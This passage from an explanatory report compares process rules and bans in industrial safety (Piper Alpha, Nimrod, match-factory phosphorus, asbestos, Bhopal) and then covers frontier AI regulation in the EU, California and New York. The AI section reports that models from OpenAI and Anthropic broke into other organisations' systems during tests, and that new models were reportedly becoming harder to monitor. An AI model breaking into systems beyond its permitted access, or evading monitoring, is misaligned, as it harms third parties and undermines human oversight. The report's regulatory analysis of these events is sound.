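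This is the best evidence that requiring firms to plan can have an effect of its own, because a trend common to all the states would have affected both groups. It also fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory that firms will carry out a plan voluntarily if it saves them money. A factory that has to trace its solvents may discover that it is paying for solvent that evaporates from an open tank, and it will buy a lid without being told to. Once the factory has made the cheap improvements, it has less to gain from the next plan, which could explain why the effect faded.

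The study has limits. The register counts pounds of chemicals released rather than the harm they do, and small users do not have to report, so a plant that falls just below the reporting threshold can look as if it has stopped polluting. States that pass planning laws may also differ from the others in ways that are hard to measure. Most importantly, toxic waste is unusual because firms can often save money by producing less of it, so the result is weak evidence about hazards that are expensive to fix.

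### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain gave its regulator much more power over offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers on the platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When another pump failed that night, the next shift started the first one, not knowing that the valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connected pipelines, and the fire grew.

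Piper Alpha already had a procedure that should have prevented the explosion. Its operator, Occidental, used a written permit system to tell each shift which equipment was out of service. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in his 1990 report that workers often departed from the system and that managers had failed to notice. A government inspector had visited the platform a month before the explosion, but Cullen thought the inspections had been too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

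He recommended that every operator write a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular operation is acceptably safe. British regulations have required safety cases since 1992. The operator has to identify everything that could cause a major accident, assess the risks, and show that it has made them "as low as reasonably practicable". It also has to describe how it will manage and audit the work. The operator may not run the platform until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has examined and accepted the case.

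In British law, "reasonably practicable" means that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, which would reject a £2 million blast wall that prevented £1 million of expected harm. Under the British rule, the operator might still have to build it. Shavell likewise argues for setting the standard of care above the efficient level.

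Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator is free to decide how much oil to produce. But the regulator can refuse a case if it thinks no available precaution is enough, and the platform then cannot operate.

British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters are so rare. If one happened every 25 years on average and safety cases made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 4 chance of having none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026.

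Smaller accidents provide more data. The American commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported in 2011 that, between 2004 and 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both, so better firms alone do not explain the difference. It may well reflect better regulation. But the European figure includes Norway, where the regulator does not formally accept safety cases, so something other than the safety case may be responsible.

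British regulators also found that having an accepted safety case did not ensure that a platform was kept in good repair. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected the maintenance of nearly 100 offshore installations and found serious weaknesses at many of them. A safety case may depend on valves closing and fire pumps starting, so someone has to keep checking that they do.

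### The Nimrod safety case

A Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct in a compartment with no means of putting out a fire. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a year or two earlier.

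*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the government, found that the people who worked on the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not tell the ministry how much remained to be done.

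The ministry's project team had delegated the job to a fairly junior official and had not supervised him properly. It had also hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger from the duct and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

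The Nimrod case is strong evidence against judging a process by its documents. The ministry had a hazard log, a contractor who knew the aircraft, an outside adviser and a formal acceptance meeting. None of these helped, because nobody involved was seriously trying to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous.

This does not mean that safety cases are useless. The ministry ran the Nimrods, paid for their safety case and decided whether to accept it. The aircraft were flying throughout, so the ministry would have had to ground its own fleet if it had refused the case. An oil company, by contrast, has to persuade a regulator that does not profit from the oil. In 2010, after the review, the government set up a separate Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying.

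### Who can judge a plan, and who can refuse it?

Checking whether a firm follows its plan is easier than checking whether the plan is any good. The Department of Agriculture has inspectors in every meat plant it regulates, but according to a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, which Coglianese and Lazer discuss, they could check only whether plants followed their plans. The inspectors had spent their careers examining carcasses by sight and smell, while judging a plan's hazard analysis takes expertise in how bacteria get into food. The department had so few people with that expertise that its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plants' plans.

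Fish processors had even less supervision. The Food and Drug Administration visited them about once a year and examined one product line each time. During about half of these visits the line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

A regulator that can judge plans also has to decide when to do so. Canada requires fish processors to get approval before using a plan, while the United States reviews plans only during later inspections. Advance approval makes it harder for a firm to run for years on a bad plan, and firms take more care when they know someone will read their plan. But it requires many more skilled reviewers. If American meat plants had needed approval first, some might have had to wait five years to open. The department would then have had to choose between stopping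 a lot of production and approving plans without studying them.

Private auditors can make up for a shortage of government ones. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that when firms choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to be a little lenient. A regulator then has to check the auditors as well.

Even a skilled reviewer depends on honest records, because no one can watch every step. An annual inspection may be enough to confirm that a fish processor has bought a refrigerator, but the processor's own temperature log is usually the only evidence that it kept the refrigerator cold for the rest of the year. One critic of HACCP argued that firms have little reason not to falsify such logs unless the law protects employees who report the falsification.

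Employees are often best placed to notice a false record. OSHA's chemical standard requires employers to consult workers on the hazard analysis and to let them read it, so an operator who knows an alarm has been broken for months can see whether the analysis assumes it works. The EPA's 2024 rule goes further by giving some workers the authority to stop an unsafe operation. The 2026 proposal would scale back that authority but keep the written plan for employee participation.

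## How have caps and bans worked in industrial safety?

Bans have worked best on substances that firms could replace cheaply. Britain had already cut a jaw disease among match workers to about one recorded case a year when it banned the phosphorus that caused it, and match makers accepted the ban largely because they had a substitute. Asbestos was harder to replace, and its producers argued that careful handling made a ban unnecessary. After the Bhopal disaster, some chemical companies adopted a different kind of limit. They kept making their products but stored far less of the dangerous ingredients.

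### White phosphorus in match factories

White phosphorus let a match light on any rough surface. Factory workers dipped wooden splints into a paste containing about 5% white phosphorus, dried them and packed them into boxes. The fumes, and perhaps the phosphorus on their hands, killed bone in some workers' jaws, usually after years of exposure. Match workers called the disease "phossy jaw".

Wood (1902), in *Report on the Manufacture of Matches*, counted 105 recorded cases of phossy jaw in Britain between 1880 and 1900, 19 of them fatal. About 1,500 people worked directly with phosphorus in 1897, most of them women and girls who packed the boxes. The true number of cases was probably higher, because firms hid some. The law had required firms to report the disease since 1891, but in 1898 a court fined Bryant and May, one of the largest match makers, for failing to report 17 cases. Devlin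 (2023), in *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'*, puts the fines and costs at £25 9s, or about 30 shillings for each hidden case.

The government preferred process rules to a ban, partly because it feared losing the export trade to foreign competitors. Factories had to install fans, provide washrooms and separate the dangerous steps from the rest. Dentists examined the workers because the disease seemed to enter through decayed teeth, and anyone who had a tooth removed needed a certificate of fitness before returning to work.

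Recorded cases fell from 21 in 1898 to 8 in 1899, 3 in 1900 and 4 in 1901. In December 1908 the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, told the House of Commons that only five cases had occurred in the previous five years, all at one of the ten firms still using white phosphorus (Hansard, 1908).

The rules were not the only cause of this. Bryant and May, which had accounted for 51 of the 105 cases, had stopped using white phosphorus by 1901 and switched to a new compound. But Wood thought the rules had encouraged manufacturers to look for such a compound, because they found one only after the rules took effect. A process rule can therefore lead firms to stop using a hazardous material by making it inconvenient to handle.

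Some danger remained even where firms obeyed the rules. When a match worker died of phosphorus poisoning in about 1907, officials visited the factory and found no breach, according to Hansard's *Death from Phosphorus Poisoning*. Gladstone thought the man had been more exposed than his fellow workers because he had one leg, worked sitting down and chewed tobacco. He had also worked with phosphorus for years before the rules existed, so his illness may have dated from then. Hansard (1905) reports another case, in which a woman had a tooth out and went straight back to packing matches without telling the firm.

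The Earl of Ronaldshay, a member of the Commons, argued that a ban was unnecessary. Nine of the ten factories had avoided the disease for five years, so he thought the tenth factory or its inspectors must have been negligent. Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill* records Gladstone's reply that the factories had achieved this only through "great trouble and continual watchfulness", and that still stricter rules would be expensive.

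In the terms of the five-project example, the remaining harm was small, at about one case a year. The deciding factor was how little was lost by giving up white phosphorus. A ban sacrifices only the benefit that the banned activity has over the next best alternative, which here was a match that worked about as well. *Annotations* (1910), a note in the British medical paper *The Hospital*, put the extra manufacturing cost at no more than 5%.

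A few years earlier, in 1902, Wood still opposed a ban unless other countries joined it. Safety matches, which use harmless red phosphorus and light only on the box, had been on sale for decades, but the public wanted matches that would strike anywhere. Safety matches were also said to spoil in the tropics, where Britain had a large export trade. Wood would support a ban if Bryant and May's compound could withstand tropical heat and other firms were free to use it.

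Britain had to solve two commercial problems before banning white phosphorus in matches. The first was imports. In 1907 Britain imported about 576 million boxes of matches other than safety matches, and most of them probably contained white phosphorus. British makers told the government that they would accept a ban if it also covered these imports, according to Hansard (1908). The second problem was that a few firms held the patents on safer recipes, so a ban would have favoured them. These firms agreed to license the patents to competitors for a nominal fee.

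The British Parliament passed a ban on white phosphorus matches in December 1908. It took effect in 1910, with an extra year for shops to sell their stock. Britain also joined a treaty that seven European countries had signed at Berne in 1906, which forbade making, importing or selling them.

The United States reached the same result with a tax. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on the safer compound, and *Annotations* (1911) blamed this for keeping its competitors on white phosphorus. The company gave up the patent in 1911 at President Taft's request. From July 1913, Congress taxed white phosphorus matches at 2 cents per hundred, or $2.88 on a gross of hundred-match boxes. Nobody could afford to pay that much, so the tax worked as a ban.

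### Asbestos and "controlled use"

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, heat-resistant fibres. Breathing the fibres can scar the lungs and cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a nearly always fatal cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. France banned all types of asbestos from the start of 1997. Canada, the main exporter of chrysotile (white asbestos) to France, complained to the World Trade Organization that the ban was an unjustified trade barrier (Reuters, 2001).

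Canada's alternative was "controlled use", a set of process rules for a few permitted products. The argument had some merit. Asbestos harms people when they inhale loose fibres, and about 90% of the chrysotile that France imported went into cement products, which hold the fibres in place. Factories can also dampen the material, extract the dust and give workers masks. Chrysotile seems less likely to cause mesothelioma than the other commercial types of asbestos. Canada also pointed out that the substitute fibres might carry their own risks, and that people would use them without comparable controls. According to Castleman's *WTO Confidential*, a critical account of the dispute, Canada claimed that regulation could make the remaining hazard "undetectable".

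The case for a ban rested on exposure after the cement leaves the factory, when builders and people repairing their own homes saw and drill it. They may not know that it contains asbestos, and no inspector is watching. The experts in the case had also found no level of exposure below which chrysotile was known to be free of cancer risk, so some people might die even with good controls.

The organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled for France in 2001. Trade law allowed the ban if it was "necessary" to protect human life, meaning that France had no reasonable alternative that would restrict trade less. All four scientific experts agreed that chrysotile cement was a danger to health. In response to Canada's objections, the judges ruled that France did not have to put a number on the danger. They also ruled that France could allow substitutes that might not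 be harmless, because the evidence indicated that they were less dangerous than chrysotile.

The panel that first heard the case had found that nobody had shown controlled use to work in general, and the judges relied on its findings. The panel also found that even where firms applied controlled use more reliably, exposure could be high enough to leave a "significant residual risk" of disease. It especially doubted that controlled use worked in the building trade and among home repairers, the main users of the cement. France had decided to halt the spread of asbestos disease, and the judges held that it could not be expected to adopt a measure that would let the same risk continue.

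This reasoning depends heavily on France's choice of goal. If a government has decided to halt a risk altogether, a process rule that leaves some of the risk cannot meet that goal, however cheap the rule is. The judges did not weigh the cost of the ban against the lives it would save, and a cost-benefit test could have come out differently for some uses of asbestos. The finding about builders is more useful for judging other hazards, because a government that can supervise a few cement factories still cannot supervise everyone who will ever drill into a wall.

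edie's *WTO upholds French asbestos ban* reports that after the ruling, a Canadian minister said controlled use gave Canada the same protection that France got from its ban. Neither country could have proved its case quickly, because mesothelioma usually appears 30 years or more after exposure. A government that relies on controls may not learn for a generation that they failed, and a ban takes as long to show results. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, yet mesothelioma still killed about 2,500 people a year there throughout the 2010s, most of them exposed long before the ban.

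A ban on new asbestos leaves the old asbestos in place. Millions of buildings still contain it, and the people who repair or demolish them need training, masks and building surveys. Process rules are the only option for this existing asbestos, since even removing it is dangerous.

### The American asbestos ban

The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but two years later the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban. The law at the time required the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that would give enough protection, and the judges found that it had not properly considered anything milder than a ban. They also objected that parts of the ban would cost too much for the number of lives saved. The agency itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives.

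American firms gave up most of their asbestos anyway. Consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Workplace exposure limits and lawsuits both contributed. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit upheld an insulation worker's claim against asbestos manufacturers. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) describes that ruling as the start of modern asbestos litigation. The decline is some evidence for Shavell's argument that firms cut back when they have to pay for the harm they do. But the claims drove many manufacturers into bankruptcy, so they never paid for all of it, and by then the victims had inhaled the fibres.

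Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and EPA tried again with *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). The largest remaining user was the chlorine industry, where some plants use asbestos screens to separate the chemicals they make. Only eight of these plants were left, and two-thirds of American chlorine already came from plants without asbestos, according to EHS Today's *EPA Bans Last Form of Asbestos*. The rule immediately barred the eight plants from importing more asbestos but gave them time to replace their screens. AIHA's *Asbestos Part 1 Chrysotile Regulation Summary*, from an association of workplace health specialists, lists deadlines of 5, 8 and 12 years.

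The second Trump administration considered rewriting the asbestos ban, then told the court that it had no current plans to do so (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*). On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every remaining challenge, both from the chemical industry, which thought the ban too strict, and from unions and health groups, which thought it too weak. The court held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026) that none of them had properly shown that the rule injured its members, which a party must do before it can sue. The ban therefore remains in force, but no court has decided whether it is lawful.

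Its survival is weak evidence of how other bans would fare. In September 2026 a different panel of the same court struck down the agency's ban on most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. The judges said that the agency had to take account of the protective equipment workers actually use and had not seriously considered feasible alternatives to a ban, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*. Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reported that Toxic-Free Future, a campaign group, replied that the solvent can kill consumers as well as workers. If a court requires proof that precautions have failed, the agency must start with a rule on how the work is done and gather evidence that the rule is inadequate before it can ban anything.

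### Bhopal and the case for storing less

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. The liquid heated up, and most of it escaped as gas over the surrounding neighbourhoods while people slept. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths. Other estimates are several times higher.

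The plant had equipment for such an emergency, but little of it was ready. Managers had switched off the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cool. The flare meant to burn off escaping gas was disconnected for repairs, and the scrubber meant to neutralise it was on standby. One response was to require better procedures, as OSHA's chemical-safety standard later did.

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and former safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, thought the more important question was why the tank held 40 tonnes. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, a chemical the plant made as a step towards a pesticide. The plant stored it for convenience, so that one part could keep running while another had stopped. Kletz had already made the general argument in a 1977 lecture, after an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. He published it as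 *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*.

He called this approach inherently safer design. A plant can hold less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, or keep it in a milder form, such as diluted or at a lower temperature. It can also have a simpler layout, so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes. After Bhopal, the American company DuPont developed a process that made methyl isocyanate and consumed it almost immediately. The pipes held only about 10 kilograms at any moment, so little could escape even if every alarm and valve failed. The Bhopal tank had held 4,000 times as much.

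A cap on stocks restricts storage without necessarily restricting production. A plant that uses its methyl isocyanate as fast as it makes it can produce as much pesticide as before. If the hazard comes from the amount in one place, a cap on stocks is therefore a much cheaper way to reduce it than a cap on production. A cap on stocks would not protect farmers from a pesticide that poisoned them when they sprayed it.

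Safety specialists express a similar preference in the hierarchy of controls, which ranks precautions by how reliably they work. The match industry tried, or could have tried, a precaution at every level.

| Level, from most to least reliable | What it means | In a match factory |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard | Stop making strike-anywhere matches |
| Substitution | Use something less dangerous | Use the safer phosphorus compound |
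| Engineering controls | Put a barrier between people and the hazard | Blow the fumes away with fans, or dip the matches by machine |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Require washing, dental checks and changes of job |
| Protective equipment | Shield the individual worker | Issue overalls |

The lower levels of the hierarchy depend on people taking precautions every day. Fans need maintenance, and a washing rule works only if workers follow it even when they are tired. A factory that has got rid of its white phosphorus no longer needs these precautions against it. But the hierarchy ranks precautions only by reliability, so it can't be used to show that elimination is worth what people give up. Most process rules apply to the lower levels, although a hazard analysis can lead a firm to choose a higher one.

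A later accident at a former Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, supports Kletz's argument. Bayer, which owned the plant by then, was still storing methyl isocyanate there in 2008 when a vessel exploded in another part of the site, killing two workers. The explosion threw debris near a tank holding about 6 tonnes of the chemical, but the tank did not leak. OSHA's chemical-safety standard covered the plant, but federal investigators found that staff had restarted the unit without finishing the required checks and had bypassed a safety device. Bayer announced in 2009 that it would cut its stock of methyl isocyanate by 80%, and in 2011 it gave up making the chemical there.

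Process rules that apply only above a certain threshold can also lead firms to cut their stocks. From 2007 to 2023, American chemical-security rules required plants with large stocks of certain chemicals to assess how terrorists might attack them and to write a security plan. Officials told Congress in 2014 that more than 3,000 plants had removed, reduced or changed their stocks so that they no longer counted as high-risk. Some might have done so anyway, but many firms seem to have preferred changing their stocks to completing the required paperwork.

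The incentive to reduce stock is strongest just above the threshold. A food warehouse with 12,000 pounds of ammonia in its refrigeration system can avoid OSHA's standard by removing a little over 2,000 pounds. A plant with 100,000 pounds would have to remove nine-tenths of its stock, so it will probably keep the ammonia and comply with the standard, even though a release there could do far more damage.

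### How limits fail

Phossy jaw came back because the match bans covered only matches. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) describes a 1925 investigation by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into new cases among people who made fireworks. Only three of the country's 57 fireworks factories used white phosphorus, and Ward collected medical histories of the disease from all three. Congress had written its tax for the match industry, where the disease was common, so the tax did not apply when fireworks makers used the same poison.

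Limits can also push production abroad. Norway and Sweden forbade the sale of white phosphorus matches at home but let factories go on making them for export, as Gladstone confirmed in Hansard (1908), so their workers could still get the disease. Britain imported 4 million gross of boxes, and foreign factories could easily have filled the gap if it had banned only domestic manufacture, but it banned imports too.

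A substitute can also be harmful. As regulators restricted chlorinated solvents in the 1990s, some makers of brake cleaner sold in California switched to hexane, which damages nerves. In 2001 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported nerve damage in three car mechanics who had used such products. The restrictions may still have been justified, because chlorinated solvents cause cancer and other illnesses, but the cases show why a regulator should study the likely replacement before imposing a limit. French officials could defend the asbestos ban partly because scientists had compared asbestos with the substitute fibres.

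A firm can often meet a threshold without reducing the danger much. OSHA counts tanks together if they are connected, or so close that one release could involve them all, but it counts distant tanks separately. A company could divide 36,000 pounds of ammonia among four distant sites and stay below 10,000 pounds at each. The worst possible accident would be smaller, but the company would have just as much ammonia and four places where it could leak. Official figures can also exaggerate the benefit. Lori Bennear, whose comparison of state planning laws found a real but temporary effect, estimated in 2008 that up to 40% of the reported fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts might reflect plants dropping below the reporting threshold.

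Storing less of a chemical can mean delivering and handling it more often. Suppose a waterworks uses 6,000 pounds of chlorine a month. Three one-ton containers would supply this, but even one would put the site above OSHA's 1,500-pound threshold. If it instead kept at most nine 150-pound cylinders on site, it would need at least five deliveries a month, and workers would have to connect 40 cylinders instead of three containers. Each leak would be much smaller, but workers would have many more chances to cause one. Transport can also be dangerous. In 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, broke open a chlorine tank car, and the gas killed nine people.

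### Conditions that the successful bans shared

Each ban that lasted came after someone had shown that a substitute worked. Bryant and May had tested its substitute compound in ordinary production, and most American chlorine plants had operated without asbestos for years. French builders were still buying asbestos cement but could get cement made with other fibres.

The bans also kept any firm from gaining an advantage by continuing to use white phosphorus. A British match maker that gave it up alone risked losing customers to cheaper imports. Opening up the patents mattered for the same reason. Once the rules treated all manufacturers alike, they asked only for time to adjust.

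A ban on a substance is also easier to enforce than rules on how workers handle it. A chemist can test a match for white phosphorus long after it has left the factory, but can't tell from the match whether the woman who packed it had washed her hands.

These successes may make bans look better than they are, because governments tend to ban things that hardly anyone still needs. *Points from the Factory Inspector’s Report*, an article in a socialist newspaper of the time, complained that the match ban touched "practically no capitalist interests", while recorded cases of lead poisoning had risen from 578 to 646 and no one was proposing to ban lead from the potteries. Lead poisoned far more workers than white phosphorus did, but it was much harder to replace.

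A few governments banned a dangerous product before it had a good substitute. Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, more than 20 years before anyone had a safe match that would strike anywhere. People there had to use safety matches, which light only when struck on the box.

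## How do today's process rules for frontier AI work?

The process rules for frontier AI closely resemble the older ones for chemicals and food. A developer studies the hazards of its own model, writes down how it will control them, and tells the government when something goes seriously wrong. The European Union's rules are the most demanding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to fine developers that break the rules or refuse to withdraw a model. California and New York require similar documents, but their laws don't give officials the power to stop a model.

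### Before release

The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. *Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

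Article 55 doesn't specify how developers should meet its duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), working as independent experts for the Commission, supplied the detail in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

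Suppose a developer has signed plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the developer may argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The Commission then decides whether to accept this argument.

The developer must have a safety framework within four weeks of the notice. This document sets out how the developer will judge and control the risks of its models. The Code requires every framework to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer defines levels of danger for each risk, usually by what a model can do. One level for biological weapons might be a model that can correct a trained biologist's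 mistakes, and the next a model that can guide a beginner through the whole process. The framework also lists the safeguards the developer will have in place when a model reaches each level.

During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time the compute used so far doubles. Before release, it tests more thoroughly. Its testers must try hard to bring out the model's full ability, because a model that fails a task when simply asked may succeed with software tools and several attempts. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one the developer has already shown to be safe. A developer that looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any is also exempt from outside testing, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

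The developer next decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Code requires it to include a safety margin. Suppose the developer sets its limit at completing 60% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack and allows a margin of 15 percentage points for abilities its testers may have missed. A model that scores 50% is then too dangerous to release as it stands. The developer has to add safeguards or restrict who can use the model, then assess it again.

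This part of the Code can stop a model, but the developer sets the risk threshold. American meat plants likewise choose the temperatures and other values their food must meet. A developer that finds its threshold inconvenient can revise its framework, as long as it explains the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The rule would become a limit if the AI Office set the threshold and no available safeguard could bring a model below it.

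Before putting the model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report with the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The report also has to describe conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the developer can release the model before anyone has read it. In this respect the Code works like the American rules for fish processors rather than the Canadian ones.

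The developer also needs a security goal that states which attackers it can keep out. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the necessary protections guard against insiders as well as network intruders. These protections matter because a thief who copied the model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### After release

The developer must keep monitoring how the model behaves in use and, for its most capable models, generally update the report at least every six months. If the model is involved in a serious incident, the deadline for first reporting it depends on the harm. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property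 or the environment.

Suppose a model working as an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breaks into another company's servers. The developer must report the incident within five days of learning that its model was involved, explaining what happened, what harm followed and how it has responded. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that.

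How the Act applies is less clear if the break-in happens during a test, before the model is on sale. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

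Two arguments support applying the Act anyway. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) indicates that an exception for purely internal uses does not extend to models with systemic risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that reading is wrong, the Act's duties begin too late to cover accidents in the laboratory.

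### What the Commission can do

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks with a developer. If they fail, it can demand documents, and if the documents are not enough, it can test the model. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it may request access to the source code and appoint outside experts to do the testing. An alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can also lead to an evaluation.

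The limit in the EU AI Act's regime is in Article 93, under which the Commission may request that a developer restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The wording does not require the developer to have skipped a procedure, so a developer could complete every test and report and still lose the European market for a model that the Commission judged too dangerous.

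This limit applies to one model at a time, and only to its availability in Europe. A developer in California could keep training the model and selling it to Americans. The Commission can also close a case without imposing the limit, by making a developer's own offer of new safeguards legally binding.

A company can be fined just for refusing such a request. The EU AI Act's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

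Even a €600 million fine may not deter a developer from skipping proper testing. Suppose testing would delay a release by three months and cost the developer €400 million in profit, and the Commission had a 1 in 2 chance of detecting and proving the violation. The expected fine would be at most €300 million, so the developer would expect to save money by skipping the tests. The threat of losing European sales could change that calculation, so the power to withdraw a model has some value as a deterrent even if the Commission never uses it.

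### What it has done so far

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Earlier in the year OpenAI offered it access to a model built for cybersecurity work, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times about Anthropic's Mythos model without agreeing on access. Officials said both companies told the Commission about their summer break-ins before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

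The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, so most of this first effort concerned copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic accidents.

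In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January, but the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their answers.

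The Commission learns from such requests what a developer knows and is willing to write down. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several campaign groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Commission has started building secure test environments in which it can examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without them, it would be like the American meat inspectors who could see whether a plant followed its plan but could not judge the plan.

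### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect a year later. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of their duties apply only to large companies.

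| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a model above 10^25 operations | Those with a model above 10^26; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as California |
| Main documents | Safety framework and model report, sent to the AI Office | Safety framework and model report, both public | Safety framework and model report, both public |
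| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The AI Office, which can test models | The state attorney general; no compulsory audit | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
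| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, on the European market | No | No |

The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this limit but kept the duties to write, publish and report.

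The American laws rely more on public disclosure than the European one does. Anyone can read a developer's framework, so journalists, researchers and rival companies can point out what is missing. This could work better than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which keeps firms' plans secret. But developers are allowed to black out trade secrets and details that would weaken their security if published, and outsiders can't rerun a company's tests on an unreleased model.

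California's SB 53 also penalises a developer that breaks its own published framework. The penalty gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to promise less in them. Chemical plant operators have a similar reason to leave out of their analyses hazards that would be expensive to fix. The law does not require an official to find a framework adequate before the developer can rely on it.

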